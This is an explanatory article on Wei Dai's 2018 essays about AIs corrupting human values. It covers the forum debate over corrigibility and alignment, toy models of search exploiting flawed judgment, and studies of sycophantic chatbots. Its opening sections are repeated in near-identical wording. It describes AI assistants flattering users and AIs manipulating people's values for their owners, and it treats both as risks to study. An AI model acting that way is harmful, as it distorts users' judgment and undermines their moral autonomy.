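# Wei Dai's "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" (2018)

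## The two posts and the debate they came from

"Three AI Safety Related Ideas" and "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" are short essays on the safety of artificial intelligence by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote the Crypto++ cryptographic library and in 1998 proposed b-money, an early design for a digital currency. Dai posted them on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for specialists. The first appeared on 13 December 2018 and the second on 16 December (GreaterWrong, 2018). In both, Dai claims that people probably have the same kinds of safety problems as machine-learning systems, so an AI that faithfully serves a person could still bring about a bad outcome.

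"Three AI Safety Related Ideas" condenses three planned posts into one. Dai argues that AI designers have an opportunity and an obligation to address safety problems in humans. He sketches an AI under the ultimate control of idealized humans, meaning real or simulated people in a safe setting who meet new experiences only when ready for them. He also warns that several approaches to AI safety may speed up the wrong sort of intellectual progress. He explains this using the polynomial hierarchy, which complexity theory uses to rank problems by how many alternating layers of "there is" and "for every" are needed to state them. AI might mostly accelerate work that resembles problems low in the hierarchy, while progress in philosophy may resemble problems high in it or outside it.

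The later post is about value corruption, a change in a person's values that the person would reject after good reflection. Dai asks how to keep well-meaning AIs from causing it by accident, and how to defend people against AIs that cause it on purpose. Well-meaning AIs could corrupt people's values by giving them power or novelty faster than their moral development can keep up, or by offering them something like a much stronger version of video games and social media. Even when sincerely trying to help, AIs could produce moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

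### The terms of the argument

Dai puts the word "aligned" in quotation marks because of how the field was using it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from November 2018, framed the problem as "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" In this usage, an aligned AI tries to do what its user or operator wants. The definition doesn't require the user's wants to be good, or to stay sound once a powerful assistant begins to satisfy them.

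The comparison with humans is based on two known failures of machine learning. One is distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it later encounters. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with a fictional cleaning robot whose strategies, learned in an office, might be dangerous on a factory floor. They were particularly worried about silent errors, in which the machine gives no sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

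The other failure is the adversarial example, an input that someone finds or builds to make a system give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. The picture looked the same to people, but the image classifier now labelled it a gibbon with more than 99 per cent confidence. Such inputs turn up when something searches for them, and the search need not be hostile. An AI that looks hard for outcomes a person will approve of may, in effect, be searching for cases where that person wrongly approves.

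*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) later grouped resilience to adversaries and to unusual situations under robustness. Dai had asked in 2018 about the robustness of a person's value function, meaning whatever in a person ranks outcomes as better or worse, treated as a function from situations to judgments.

A corrigible AI is willing to let the people in charge correct it, redirect it or shut it down. Many researchers hoped that corrigibility would make mistakes about values survivable. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought that a corrigible AI would also help correct its own mistakes. Even with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences, it would know that the overseer wants it to understand them better, so early errors would tend to shrink.

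Christiano's plan for building such systems was iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which trains stronger AIs step by step from the judgments of humans assisted by weaker AIs. In each round, a human overseer splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current AI and combines the answers. Engineers then train a new model to produce the combined answer directly, and that model becomes the assistant for the next round. A commenter under "Three AI Safety Related Ideas" pointed out that humans also enter IDA as the users whom the finished system is supposed to help get what they "really" want. Designers can select and train the overseers, but they cannot replace the users with better ones.

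### The exchange under "Clarifying AI Alignment"

Dai worked out much of the argument a few weeks before the posts, in the comments under Christiano's essay "Clarifying AI Alignment", which Christiano had published in April 2018 and the Alignment Forum republished in November. Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, and he meant this as a statement about motives only. If an AI buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, but the operator actually prefers oranges, the AI is mistaken but still aligned.

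Rohin Shah, who wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, welcomed the split between an AI's motivation and its competence. He thought it isolated the urgent problem, since an AI that is at least trying to help seems much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Dai also found the split useful but disagreed about which problems were urgent. Helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation had both been classed as "competence" problems, with the suggestion that they could wait. To illustrate his concern, Dai pasted in a section of a draft on how "aligned" AIs might unintentionally corrupt human values. That draft became the core of "Two Neglected Problems".

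Christiano agreed that the problem was real but disputed its priority. In scenarios where superhuman AI arrives fairly soon, he guessed that misalignment would destroy perhaps 20 per cent of the value of the future, and that work on how society's values change would be maybe ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. Dai thought that well-motivated AIs that corrupt values posed about as much risk as badly motivated ones, and put both risks above 20 per cent in the same scenarios. He said that about twenty people worked full-time on motivation and, as far as he knew, nobody worked on value corruption, so even a tenfold difference in risk would justify having two people work on it. Christiano was happy with that ratio. These figures are guesses and are not directly comparable, because Christiano's factor of ten described the return on research while Dai's comparison was about the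 value at stake. Even so, both men's estimates support the claim that the problem was neglected.

The part of the thread most relevant to the later posts began with Shah's view of how a well-motivated AI would behave. He thought it would easily see that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai objected that "irreversible" and "high-impact" have no meaning until one knows what matters. A negative utilitarian, who prioritizes reducing suffering, might think all available resources should go into stopping the technological progress that leads to space colonization, and so see any other use of them as an irreversible loss. Shah replied that the AI could predict which actions a human would find crazy and get approval before taking them, much as most employees have a sense of what to clear with a manager.

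Dai answered by asking Shah to think of the human as a "really badly designed AI". Nobody understands its architecture, it is full of security holes, and it does not know its own ultimate goals. It is safe only in the sense that it has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs. A much more powerful system cannot ask such an AI arbitrary questions and treat any answer as permission.

The AI would instead have to break the choice into smaller questions that the person can handle safely, then infer from the answers what the person would say about the whole choice if they could consider it safely. This is considerably harder than asking for approval. The AI may corrupt the person by asking an unsafe question, or infer badly and act on an approval the person would never have given. Shah's analogy of the employee and the manager leaves out this difficulty because it treats a request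 for approval as harmless to the manager.

Shah replied that Dai was imagining a human who must correctly answer any question of the form "is this action a good thing to do?" He said designers could instead gradually expand what the AI does and give people time to figure out what they want. He pictured very risk-averse humans who would deliberate at length before approving anything that seemed particularly impactful.

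This greatly weakens the image of a machine firing unanswerable questions at a bewildered person, but it works only where the people in charge are willing and able to be cautious. Dai asked about operators who would not be cautious, the harm that even a few corrupted people and their AIs could do, and the disadvantage a cautious AI would have in competing with a less scrupulous one. Shah granted that competition makes the problems harder. He expected the remedy to come mostly from coordination among people rather than from AI design, and called himself weakly optimistic about it.

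Dai then asked why, if humanity can coordinate well enough to hold back corrupting technologies, it could not also hold back AI until someone has solved the motivation problem at leisure. Shah saw two differences. AI development is already under way, whereas no settled habits yet exist about how to use very advanced AI, and people find it easier to bind their future selves than their present ones. Dai replied that both points had once been true of AI development itself. Shah had offered his reasons as after-the-fact support for an intuition, and this argument seems to me the weaker half of his case. It would have wrongly predicted restraint in the past, so it needs some further reason to be trusted about the future.

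## The two posts and the debate they came from

"Three AI Safety Related Ideas" and "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" are short essays on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote the Crypto++ cryptographic library and in 1998 proposed b-money, an early design for a digital currency. Dai posted them on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and on its companion site for specialists, the Alignment Forum. The archive of GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative front end to LessWrong, lists the first under 13 December 2018 and the second under 16 December. Dai argues in both that people probably have the same kinds of safety problems as machine-learning systems, so an AI that faithfully serves a person could still bring about a bad outcome.

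"Three AI Safety Related Ideas" condenses three planned posts into one. Dai argues that AI designers have an opportunity and an obligation to address safety problems in humans. He also sketches an AI under the ultimate control of idealized humans, meaning real or simulated people in a safe setting who encounter new experiences only when they are ready. Finally, he warns that several approaches to alignment may speed up the wrong sort of intellectual progress. He explains this using the polynomial hierarchy, which complexity theory uses to rank problems by how many alternating layers of "there is" and "for every" are needed to state them. AI might mostly accelerate work that resembles problems low in the hierarchy, while progress in philosophy may resemble problems high in it or outside it.

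The later post is about value corruption, a change in a person's values that the person would reject after good reflection. Dai asks how to keep well-meaning AIs from causing it by accident, and how to defend people against AIs that cause it on purpose. AIs could cause it by accident if they gave people power or novelty faster than those people could mature morally, or offered them something like a much stronger version of video games and social media. Even an AI sincerely trying to help could produce moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

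### The terms of the argument

Dai puts "aligned" in quotation marks because of how the field was using the word. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from November 2018, framed the problem as a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" In this usage, an aligned AI tries to do what its user or operator wants. The definition doesn't require those wants to be good, or to stay sound once a powerful assistant begins to satisfy them.

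The comparison with humans draws on two known failures of machine learning. One is distributional shift, when a system meets situations that differ from those it learned from. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the example of a fictional cleaning robot whose strategies, learned in an office, might be dangerous on a factory floor. They were particularly worried about silent errors, where the machine gives no sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

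The other failure is the adversarial example, an input that someone finds or builds to make a system give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. The picture looked the same to humans, but the image classifier now labelled it a gibbon with more than 99 per cent confidence. A search can turn up such inputs even without hostile intent. An AI that looks hard for outcomes a person will approve of may, in effect, be searching for cases where that person's approval is mistaken.

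*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) later put resilience to adversaries and to unusual situations under the single heading of robustness. Dai asked about the robustness of a person's value function, meaning whatever in a person ranks outcomes as better or worse, treated as a function from situations to judgments.

A corrigible AI lets the people in charge correct it, redirect it or shut it down. Some researchers hoped this would make mistakes about values survivable. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, also argued that a corrigible AI with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences would still know that the overseer wants it to understand them better. It would therefore help with its own correction, and early errors would tend to shrink.

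Christiano's plan for building such systems was iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which trains stronger AIs step by step from the judgments of humans assisted by weaker AIs. In each round, a human splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current AI, and combines the answers. Engineers then train a new model to produce the combined answer directly, and that model becomes the assistant for the next round. A commenter under "Three AI Safety Related Ideas" pointed out that humans are also part of IDA as the users whom the finished system is supposed to help get what they "really" want. Designers can select and train the humans who oversee training, but they can't replace the users with better ones.

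### The exchange under "Clarifying AI Alignment"

Dai worked out much of the argument in public a few weeks before the posts, in the comments under Christiano's essay "Clarifying AI Alignment", which Christiano had published in April 2018 and the Alignment Forum reran in November. Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns only the AI's motives, so an AI that buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them is aligned even if the operator actually prefers oranges.

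Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a regular digest of research in the field, welcomed the split between an AI's motivation and its competence. He thought it isolated the urgent problem, motivation, since an AI that is at least trying to help seems much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Dai also found the split useful but disagreed about which problems were urgent. He objected that it treated helping people understand their own values, and defending those values against manipulation, as matters of "competence", which suggested that they could wait. To illustrate, he pasted in a section of a draft on how "aligned" AIs might unintentionally corrupt human values, material that went into "Two Neglected Problems".

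Christiano agreed that the problem was real but disputed its priority. In scenarios where superhuman AI arrives fairly soon, he guessed that misalignment would destroy perhaps 20 per cent of the value of the future, and that work on how society's values change would be perhaps a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment. Dai thought the risk from well-motivated AIs that corrupt values was about as large as the risk from badly motivated ones, and that both were above 20 per cent in the same scenarios. He added that about twenty people worked full-time on motivation and, as far as he knew, nobody on value corruption, so even a tenfold difference in risk would justify two people working on the latter. Christiano was happy with that ratio. These figures are guesses and are not quite comparable, because Christiano's factor of ten described the return on research, while Dai was comparing the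 value at stake. But by either set of estimates, the field was giving the problem too little attention.

In the part of the thread most relevant to the later posts, Shah thought a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai objected that "irreversible" and "high-impact" have no meaning until one knows what matters. A negative utilitarian, for whom reducing suffering is what counts, might think all available resources should go into stopping the technological progress that leads to space colonization, and would therefore see spending them on anything else as an irreversible loss. Shah replied that the AI could instead predict which actions a human would find crazy and get approval before taking them, much as most employees have a sense of what to clear with a manager.

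In reply, Dai asked Shah to think of the human as a "really badly designed AI". Nobody understands its architecture, it is full of security holes, and it does not know its own ultimate goals. It is safe only in the sense that it has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs. Dai argued that a much more powerful system clearly cannot ask such a machine arbitrary questions and treat its answers as permission.

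Instead of asking directly, the AI would have to break the choice into smaller questions that the person can handle safely, then infer from the answers what the person would say about the whole choice if they could consider it safely. This is considerably harder than asking. An unsafe question may corrupt the person, and a bad inference would lead the AI to act on an approval that the person would never have given. Shah's comparison to an employee and a manager leaves this out, since it treats a request for approval as harmless to the manager.

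Shah replied that Dai was imagining a human who must correctly answer any question about whether an action is good. He suggested that designers could instead gradually expand what the AI does and give people time to figure out what they want. He pictured very risk-averse humans who would deliberate at length before approving anything that seemed particularly impactful.

This greatly weakens the picture of an AI overwhelming a confused person with questions they can't answer. But it works only if the people in charge are willing and able to be cautious. Dai asked about operators who would not be cautious, the harm that even a few corrupted people and their AIs could do, and the competitive disadvantage a cautious AI would face against a less cautious one. Shah agreed that competition makes the problems harder. He expected the remedy to come mostly from coordination among people rather than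 from AI design, and said he was weakly optimistic about it.

Dai then challenged this optimism by asking why humanity, if it can coordinate well enough to hold back corrupting technologies, could not also hold back AI until someone has had time to solve the motivation problem. Shah saw two differences. AI development is already under way, whereas there are no settled norms yet about what to use very advanced AI for, and people find it easier to bind their future selves than their present ones. Dai asked whether the same argument would have sounded good before AI development began. The question is awkward for Shah's side because the same reasoning would have predicted restraint in developing AI, which did not happen.

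In *The argument from philosophical difficulty*, published a few months later, Dai (2019) starts from the premise that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and lists ways this could happen. For example, people might solve the questions in advance, or work out metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress, and program it into an AI. Another scenario relies on corrigibility. AIs obey their users, some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until the questions are answered. Dai explained that his writings on human safety problems were partly a response to this suggestion, and that they outlined how hard it would be to keep humans "safe" in it. The posts therefore focus on AIs that work as intended, since the scenario assumes obedient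 AI and depends on users staying sound until the philosophy is done.

### Whether the parallel was new

In the discussion of "Two Neglected Problems", Dai asked why he seemed to be the first person to point out, or at least publicize, a parallel he found obvious. He saw humans as a kind of machine intelligence that nobody designed with much foresight, and asked why they wouldn't have the same safety problems as machine learning systems. He had raised this with researchers before and mostly got no response. He wondered whether they were too absorbed in narrow technical problems, afraid of bad publicity, or unwilling to look at evidence that safety might be harder than they thought.

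A commenter replied that the subject was under-discussed but had come up around IDA, which succeeds only if humans can play their part safely, and in discussions of coherent extrapolated volition and superstimuli. But people had mostly not formulated these concerns as "ML safety problems in humans". The commenter thought this framing was productive because it lets researchers check each known machine failure for a human counterpart. Dai agreed, but said this left unanswered his question of why people who knew the machine failures intimately had not used the framing if it was so natural.

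Other replies came closer to an answer. One commenter had been applying distributional shift to nearly everything, including human values, since about May 2018, but only in conversation. The same person recalled discussions at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley about whether humans have adversarial examples, though usually in vision rather than in values. They also suggested that silence on a forum is weak evidence of agreement, since people who agree with a post tend to say nothing. Another commenter, a leading advocate of work on AI motivation, had deliberately left out the parallel. This commenter wrote that hardly anyone disputed that people behave badly on some inputs, but that the available remedies look quite different from those for software security holes.

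One precursor is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004, which would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This already implies that their present wants are a poor guide. Another is the idea of superstimuli, artificial signals that trigger an instinct more strongly than the natural thing does, as when a bird prefers an oversized dummy egg to its own. The closest in time is Scott Alexander's 2018 essay "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life", in which he observed that moral theories that agree about everyday cases give wildly different advice in extreme ones. One forum commenter noted that the end of the essay more or less describes distributional shift, and another said, more exactly, that Alexander was describing how humans fail to be robust to it.

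Dai's claim to have been first therefore holds for his formulation, but not for the underlying worry. He more or less acknowledged this in early 2019, when he cited coherent extrapolated volition as an idea that clearly took human safety problems into account. His formulation did give the subject a name, and LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* tag now groups both posts with newer writing. In November 2025, Dai included human-AI safety in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, a list of risks that he thought might still need explaining to AI researchers, company leaders and policymakers.

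## Human values as a learned function that fails on unfamiliar inputs

The problem of accidental value corruption arises because evolution, upbringing and culture shape a person's sense of better and worse through a fairly narrow range of situations. Within that range, most judgments are consistent, since people have met similar cases before and have had some chance to notice their mistakes. But this process doesn't determine what a person should think about cases far outside it.

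A powerful AI makes many unfamiliar situations possible and searches among them for the ones the person rates highest. Dai suspects that human value systems would then stop applying, or would give more or less random answers. An AI that acts on those answers is still doing what its user wants, but those wants are now poor evidence of what is good, even by the user's own standards. Dai accepts that new technologies, including new addictions, would cause some of these problems without AI. He expects AI to make them much worse, because by default it would speed up such technologies more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle them.

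### Four routes to corrupted values

Dai describes four ways in which a well-meaning AI could do this damage. The simplest is that people gain power, or find themselves in new situations, faster than their moral development can keep up. His best example came in a reply to a commenter who trusted gut feeling over reflection. The commenter worried that a grand theory of society might require killing a whole class of people, despite the gut feeling that killing so many is wrong.

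Dai answered with an example in which a player with a very powerful computer finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. May the player shut the game down? Does it help to save the game first, even if the player never plans to resume it? What if the player can't save the game but could recreate the same creatures from a random seed, the number that fixes how the game unfolds? What if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game across the galaxy, or in a second copy on the same machine? And does the player owe the creatures happier lives than they would naturally have?

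Ordinary intuitions about killing give little help in deciding whether to shut the game down, because people don't have backups. Dai also argues that never shutting it down isn't a safe default, because if shutting it down is fine, keeping it running could waste resources that would create more value elsewhere. He agreed that reflection often goes wrong too, and came to think that people should use gut feeling and reflection as checks on each other.

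The example shows how quickly intuition stops helping, but the player at least knows that the question is hard. In Dai's other routes, the person may feel no doubt at all, which is more worrying. An AI could offer options that are irresistible to some parts of human motivation, as a casino does for a compulsive gambler. The gambler may sincerely believe that gambling is ruining his life, so an AI that infers his values from his behavior would get them wrong. One commenter doubted that this danger was neglected, because a future in which almost everyone lives in addictive virtual reality is one of the easiest catastrophes to imagine.

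An AI could also go wrong by trying hard to find out what people most want or like, because the options people rate highest may be the ones they misjudge most. It might also produce persuasive but wrong arguments at the user's request. These arguments do a different kind of harm from strange situations, because they can change how the user judges everything afterwards.

### What a search does to flawed judgment

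A toy calculation, original to this reference, shows how a search can exploit honest errors. Suppose the options' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person's judged value for each option is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. The AI looks at 1,000 options and picks the one the person judges best.

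The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. Judged values have a standard deviation of √(1 + *s*²), so the winner's judged value averages 3.24 × √(1 + *s*²). On average, a fraction 1/(1 + *s*²) of that is true value, so the winner's expected true value is 3.24/√(1 + *s*²). If *s* is 0.1, this is about 3.2, nearly the best available. If *s* is 3, it is only about 1.0, although the person judges the winner to be worth about 10.

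The errors don't have to be large for every option. Suppose 990 of the options are familiar, with an error of 0.1, and ten are strange, with an error of 3. One of the strange options is then chosen about four times in five, and the chosen option's expected true value drops from 3.2 to about 1.1. A careful judge of familiar options can therefore choose badly when a search includes a few unfamiliar ones.

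The model assumes normal distributions, independent errors and a "true value" to measure against, and its result depends on each assumption. With normal distributions, the winning option is still better than a random pick on average, so the calculation shows waste and false confidence but not disaster. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the search does little better than picking at random. It can do worse than random if whatever makes an option attractive also makes it harmful, as with an addictive drug.

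### Objections to the analogy

One commenter under "Two Neglected Problems" thought the analogy was weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and often know when their judgment is unreliable. The commenter expected quick value judgments to be horribly wrong outside current environments, but wasn't convinced that careful reasoning would fail in the same way. Dai replied that reasoning might eventually reach correct judgments, given enough time and friendly people to talk to, but that it can often be wrong in the meantime. Dai added that perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever reach correct judgments this way.

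Dai granted that the confusion people feel when intuition and reasoning disagree acts as a safety mechanism. It fails when both are wrong in the same direction, as in motivated thinking, or when a person trusts one so much that it overrides the other. Even when it works, a confused person may not know what the safe choice is. Dai thought the mechanism might often be enough to protect people from other humans, though he suggested Nazism and cults as cases where it failed. He doubted that it would protect them from much stronger optimization.

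The commenter mostly agreed, but pointed out that explicit human reasoning has worked well far from the environment in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on images almost identical to their training data. This difference is real, but much of the success of human reasoning is in science and engineering, where a failed prediction or a collapsed bridge exposes the mistake. A bad value judgment may never be exposed in this way, so that success gives less reason to trust human reasoning about values than about facts.

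An advocate of work on AI motivation, who had left out the parallel between human values and learned functions, asked what it adds to the familiar point that people behave badly on some inputs. Dai answered that it had changed his view of how common the bad inputs are. He had thought of human failures as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. He now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of inputs, with a lot of bad behavior around it. Engineers can fix bugs one at a time, but if Dai's picture is right, an AI has to keep people inside the sensible region or extend it slowly. The analogy makes this picture plausible but doesn't show that it is true of human values.

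One commenter raised a more philosophical objection. A classifier that calls a panda a gibbon is wrong about the panda, but a person's values are themselves the standard, so it is unclear what they could be wrong about. Dai had no formal answer, but he said it didn't seem right to treat random behavior outside the sensible region as someone's "real values" and maximize it. The commenter replied that all basic values are arbitrary in a sense, since nothing further justifies them, and expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random.

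Dai still thought that values learned in childhood about familiar situations, or values with a deep philosophical justification, seemed less arbitrary than a value someone holds because a cosmic ray hit their brain. But he also revised his view, suggesting that values apply to a person's mental model of the world, so the person can't evaluate a situation that is too alien. On this view, some of the danger lies in beliefs rather than values. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities may work like adversarial examples against the part of the brain that estimates how much good an action does.

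Vision researchers have had a similar difficulty setting a standard for human mistakes. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, pointed out that if a mistake meant a departure from human judgment, adversarial examples for humans would be impossible. They instead judged hurried viewers' answers against what people see when they have plenty of time. For values, the closest equivalent is what a person would think after good reflection, but nobody can check that by letting the person look for longer.

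This standard also helps with a dilemma that another commenter posed. If people can never identify the inputs on which their values fail, the problem is hopeless. If they can, their complete values are already immune, and an accurate AI model of those values would be too. But people often recognize a mistake only later, or only in good conditions. An AI could use that recognition only if it knew which of a person's reactions to trust, and a model that predicts every reaction perfectly doesn't provide that knowledge.

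The commenter who had asked about the standard also expected a superintelligent AI to foresee value corruption and try to avoid it. Dai replied that under some alignment schemes, the AI would care about the problem only as much as its user does. Dai added that even if the user is concerned, asking them for guidance can corrupt their values, and too much caution could leave the AI unable to act or force it into poor choices that only seem safe.

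Another commenter objected that one ethical system may count as improvement what another counts as corruption, and added that once people and AIs live closely together, it becomes increasingly hard to work out what values people would have had without AI. Defining corruption by the person's own reflection avoids choosing between ethical systems from outside, but people may still disagree about what good reflection is. For example, a devout person could see a loss of faith as corruption while a skeptic sees it as growth, because they have different ideas of clear thinking.

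### Adversarial tests of perception and choice

Dai has said he would love to see empirical evidence of how much of a problem this is. Some of the closest early experiments dealt with vision. Elsayed and colleagues used ten image-recognition networks to find small changes that made the networks mistake one thing for another, such as a cat for a dog. They then flashed the altered pictures at 38 people, usually for 63 milliseconds, and asked which of two things each picture showed. People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. They also made more than on copies with the added pattern flipped upside down, so the loss of picture quality wasn't the only cause. But viewers with no time limit generally saw the altered pictures correctly.

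Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that adversarial images have a small effect on people even without time pressure. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph and chose, for example, the more cat-like. Their choices matched the networks' outputs roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Neither choice was a mistake, since both versions came from the same photograph. People therefore share some of the networks' sensitivities, but they are much harder to fool when they can take their time. In vision, at least, this supports the commenter who trusted slower thought.

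In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained a neural network to predict how people play simple games. They then trained a second program to steer this simulated player's choices, and tried it on real people. In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw whether each choice earned a reward. The program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, yet 157 people chose its target square 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they favoured neither. The program steered them by assigning the other square's rewards to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square.

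In another game, players had to press a key for common signals and hold back for rare ones. When the program reordered the signals, average errors over 350 trials rose from 9.5 to 11.7. In an investment game, a program trained to maximize its own earnings made generous repayments at first, then cut them sharply. A version trained to equalize earnings also succeeded, which is relevant to Dai's point that this kind of search needs no hostile intent. The program needs only a goal and a good enough model of the person. But the players were making choices in small games for small payments, and the experiments don't show that their values changed.

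### Flattering assistants and real conversations

In the game with the squares, players responded quite sensibly to a misleading selection of rewards. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a similar account of sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with or flatter users. A sycophantic AI picks examples that would be likely if the user's hypothesis were true, rather than ones that reflect how the world works. A rational user who treats these examples as a fair sample will grow more confident without getting closer to the truth. In the paper's experiment, the confidence of 105 people using a GPT model with its default behavior rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds. This is a problem for any remedy that only improves people's reasoning, because good reasoning from selected evidence can still lead to a bad conclusion.

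Sycophancy can also affect moral judgment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared human responses with those of 11 AI models, including older ones such as GPT-4o. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

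Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either flattered at about the rate of commercial systems or didn't flatter. People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. Telling them that the reply came from an AI instead of a person made no significant difference.

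An earlier preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggests a mechanism. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective, so the user may have judged reasonably from one-sided information, as in the game with the squares. The experiments compared two kinds of chatbot, so they don't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from the other chatbot making them more willing to apologize.

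They also measured a judgment about only one conflict, right after one interaction. A participant could see this case differently without changing their view of when people ought to apologize. A change of values should last and carry over to other cases, and it would count as corruption in Dai's sense only if the person would reject it after good reflection. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a trial of deliberate persuasion, provides some evidence that changed judgments can last. Moral ratings were still different among the 47 participants who came back two weeks later. But the follow-up used the same scenarios, so even this trial doesn't show a general change in values.

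The best evidence on everyday use comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for users handing their moral judgments over to the AI, which risks its values overriding theirs. Severe cases, where a user did this systematically, made up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. A broader measure, which also covered distorted beliefs and delegated personal decisions, flagged about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as moderate or severe.

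These figures describe potential harm. The researchers found signs of actual distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actions against the user's values in 0.018 per cent, but detected no distortion of value judgments. That last result is hard to interpret because the method relied on signs within a single conversation, such as a user expressing regret. Someone whose values had changed might not regret anything, so the method is least able to detect this kind of harm, which was Dai's main worry.

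Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This may reflect a real wish to defer to someone else, and not just a weakness that AI exploits. But developers use such approval to train assistants, often through a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people will like. The researchers tested one trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it still sometimes scored the reply with more potential for harm higher. Training an assistant to score well with such a model means searching for replies people like, which can reward replies that distort their judgment.

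## Deliberate manipulation of people's values by AIs

Dai's other neglected problem is that people and AIs may deliberately corrupt others' values, whereas an assistant that learns to win approval can distort its user's judgment without anyone intending it. He expected a world with many AIs, some unaligned and others aligned to different owners. Each owner would have a strong incentive to use AI to shift other people's values in ways that benefit the owner, even when the others lose more than the owner gains.

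Alignment doesn't remove this incentive. When Shah suggested that a world run mostly by aligned AIs would leave little opportunity for manipulation, Dai replied that if Alice sees something to gain by manipulating Bob, an AI aligned to Alice won't stop her from using it for that. The AI does what Alice wants because she, not Bob, is its user.

An example, with numbers made up for this report, illustrates the effect of this incentive. Alice and Bob each have an AI that can manipulate the other person. The manipulator gains 3 and the target loses 10, judged by the values the target held before being manipulated.

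| | Bob refrains | Bob manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice refrains** | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice −10, Bob 3 |
| **Alice manipulates** | Alice 3, Bob −10 | Alice −7, Bob −7 |

Alice ends up 3 better off by manipulating Bob, whatever he does, and the same is true for Bob. Both therefore manipulate and end at −7, although each would have had 0 if both had refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When people face such a dilemma repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can keep them cooperating, but that threat is weaker here because someone whose values have been changed may no longer see the change as a loss.

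Manipulation is harder to deter when attempts cost less. If an attempt costs 1 and a defense blocks a fraction *q* of attempts, the expected gain is 3(1 − *q*) − 1, which falls to zero when the defense blocks two-thirds of attempts. If AI cuts the cost to 0.03, the defense has to block 99 per cent to remove the gain. The example leaves out laws, reputation and any concern Alice has for Bob, all of which could change the result.

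### Why attack may be easier than defense

Dai thought AIs would learn to manipulate people more easily than to protect them from manipulation. An attacker can measure success directly, by checking whether the target has accepted the new values or started to act in ways that benefit the attacker. A machine-learning system can then try many approaches and keep the ones that score well.

A defender has no comparable score, because it is unclear how to distinguish manipulation from useful information or discussion. Both can change people's minds using true statements. An AI can't protect its user by blocking everything likely to change the user's mind, since that would block good arguments too, or by allowing whatever the user finds convincing, since that would allow the most effective manipulation. In a later forum discussion, one participant hoped that AIs could recognize philosophy optimized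 for persuasion, and another asked how to train an AI to do that.

A person could avoid this manipulation by cutting off all outside contact, including with other people, since they might be speaking for someone else's AI. Dai thought such isolation would badly harm the person's moral development.

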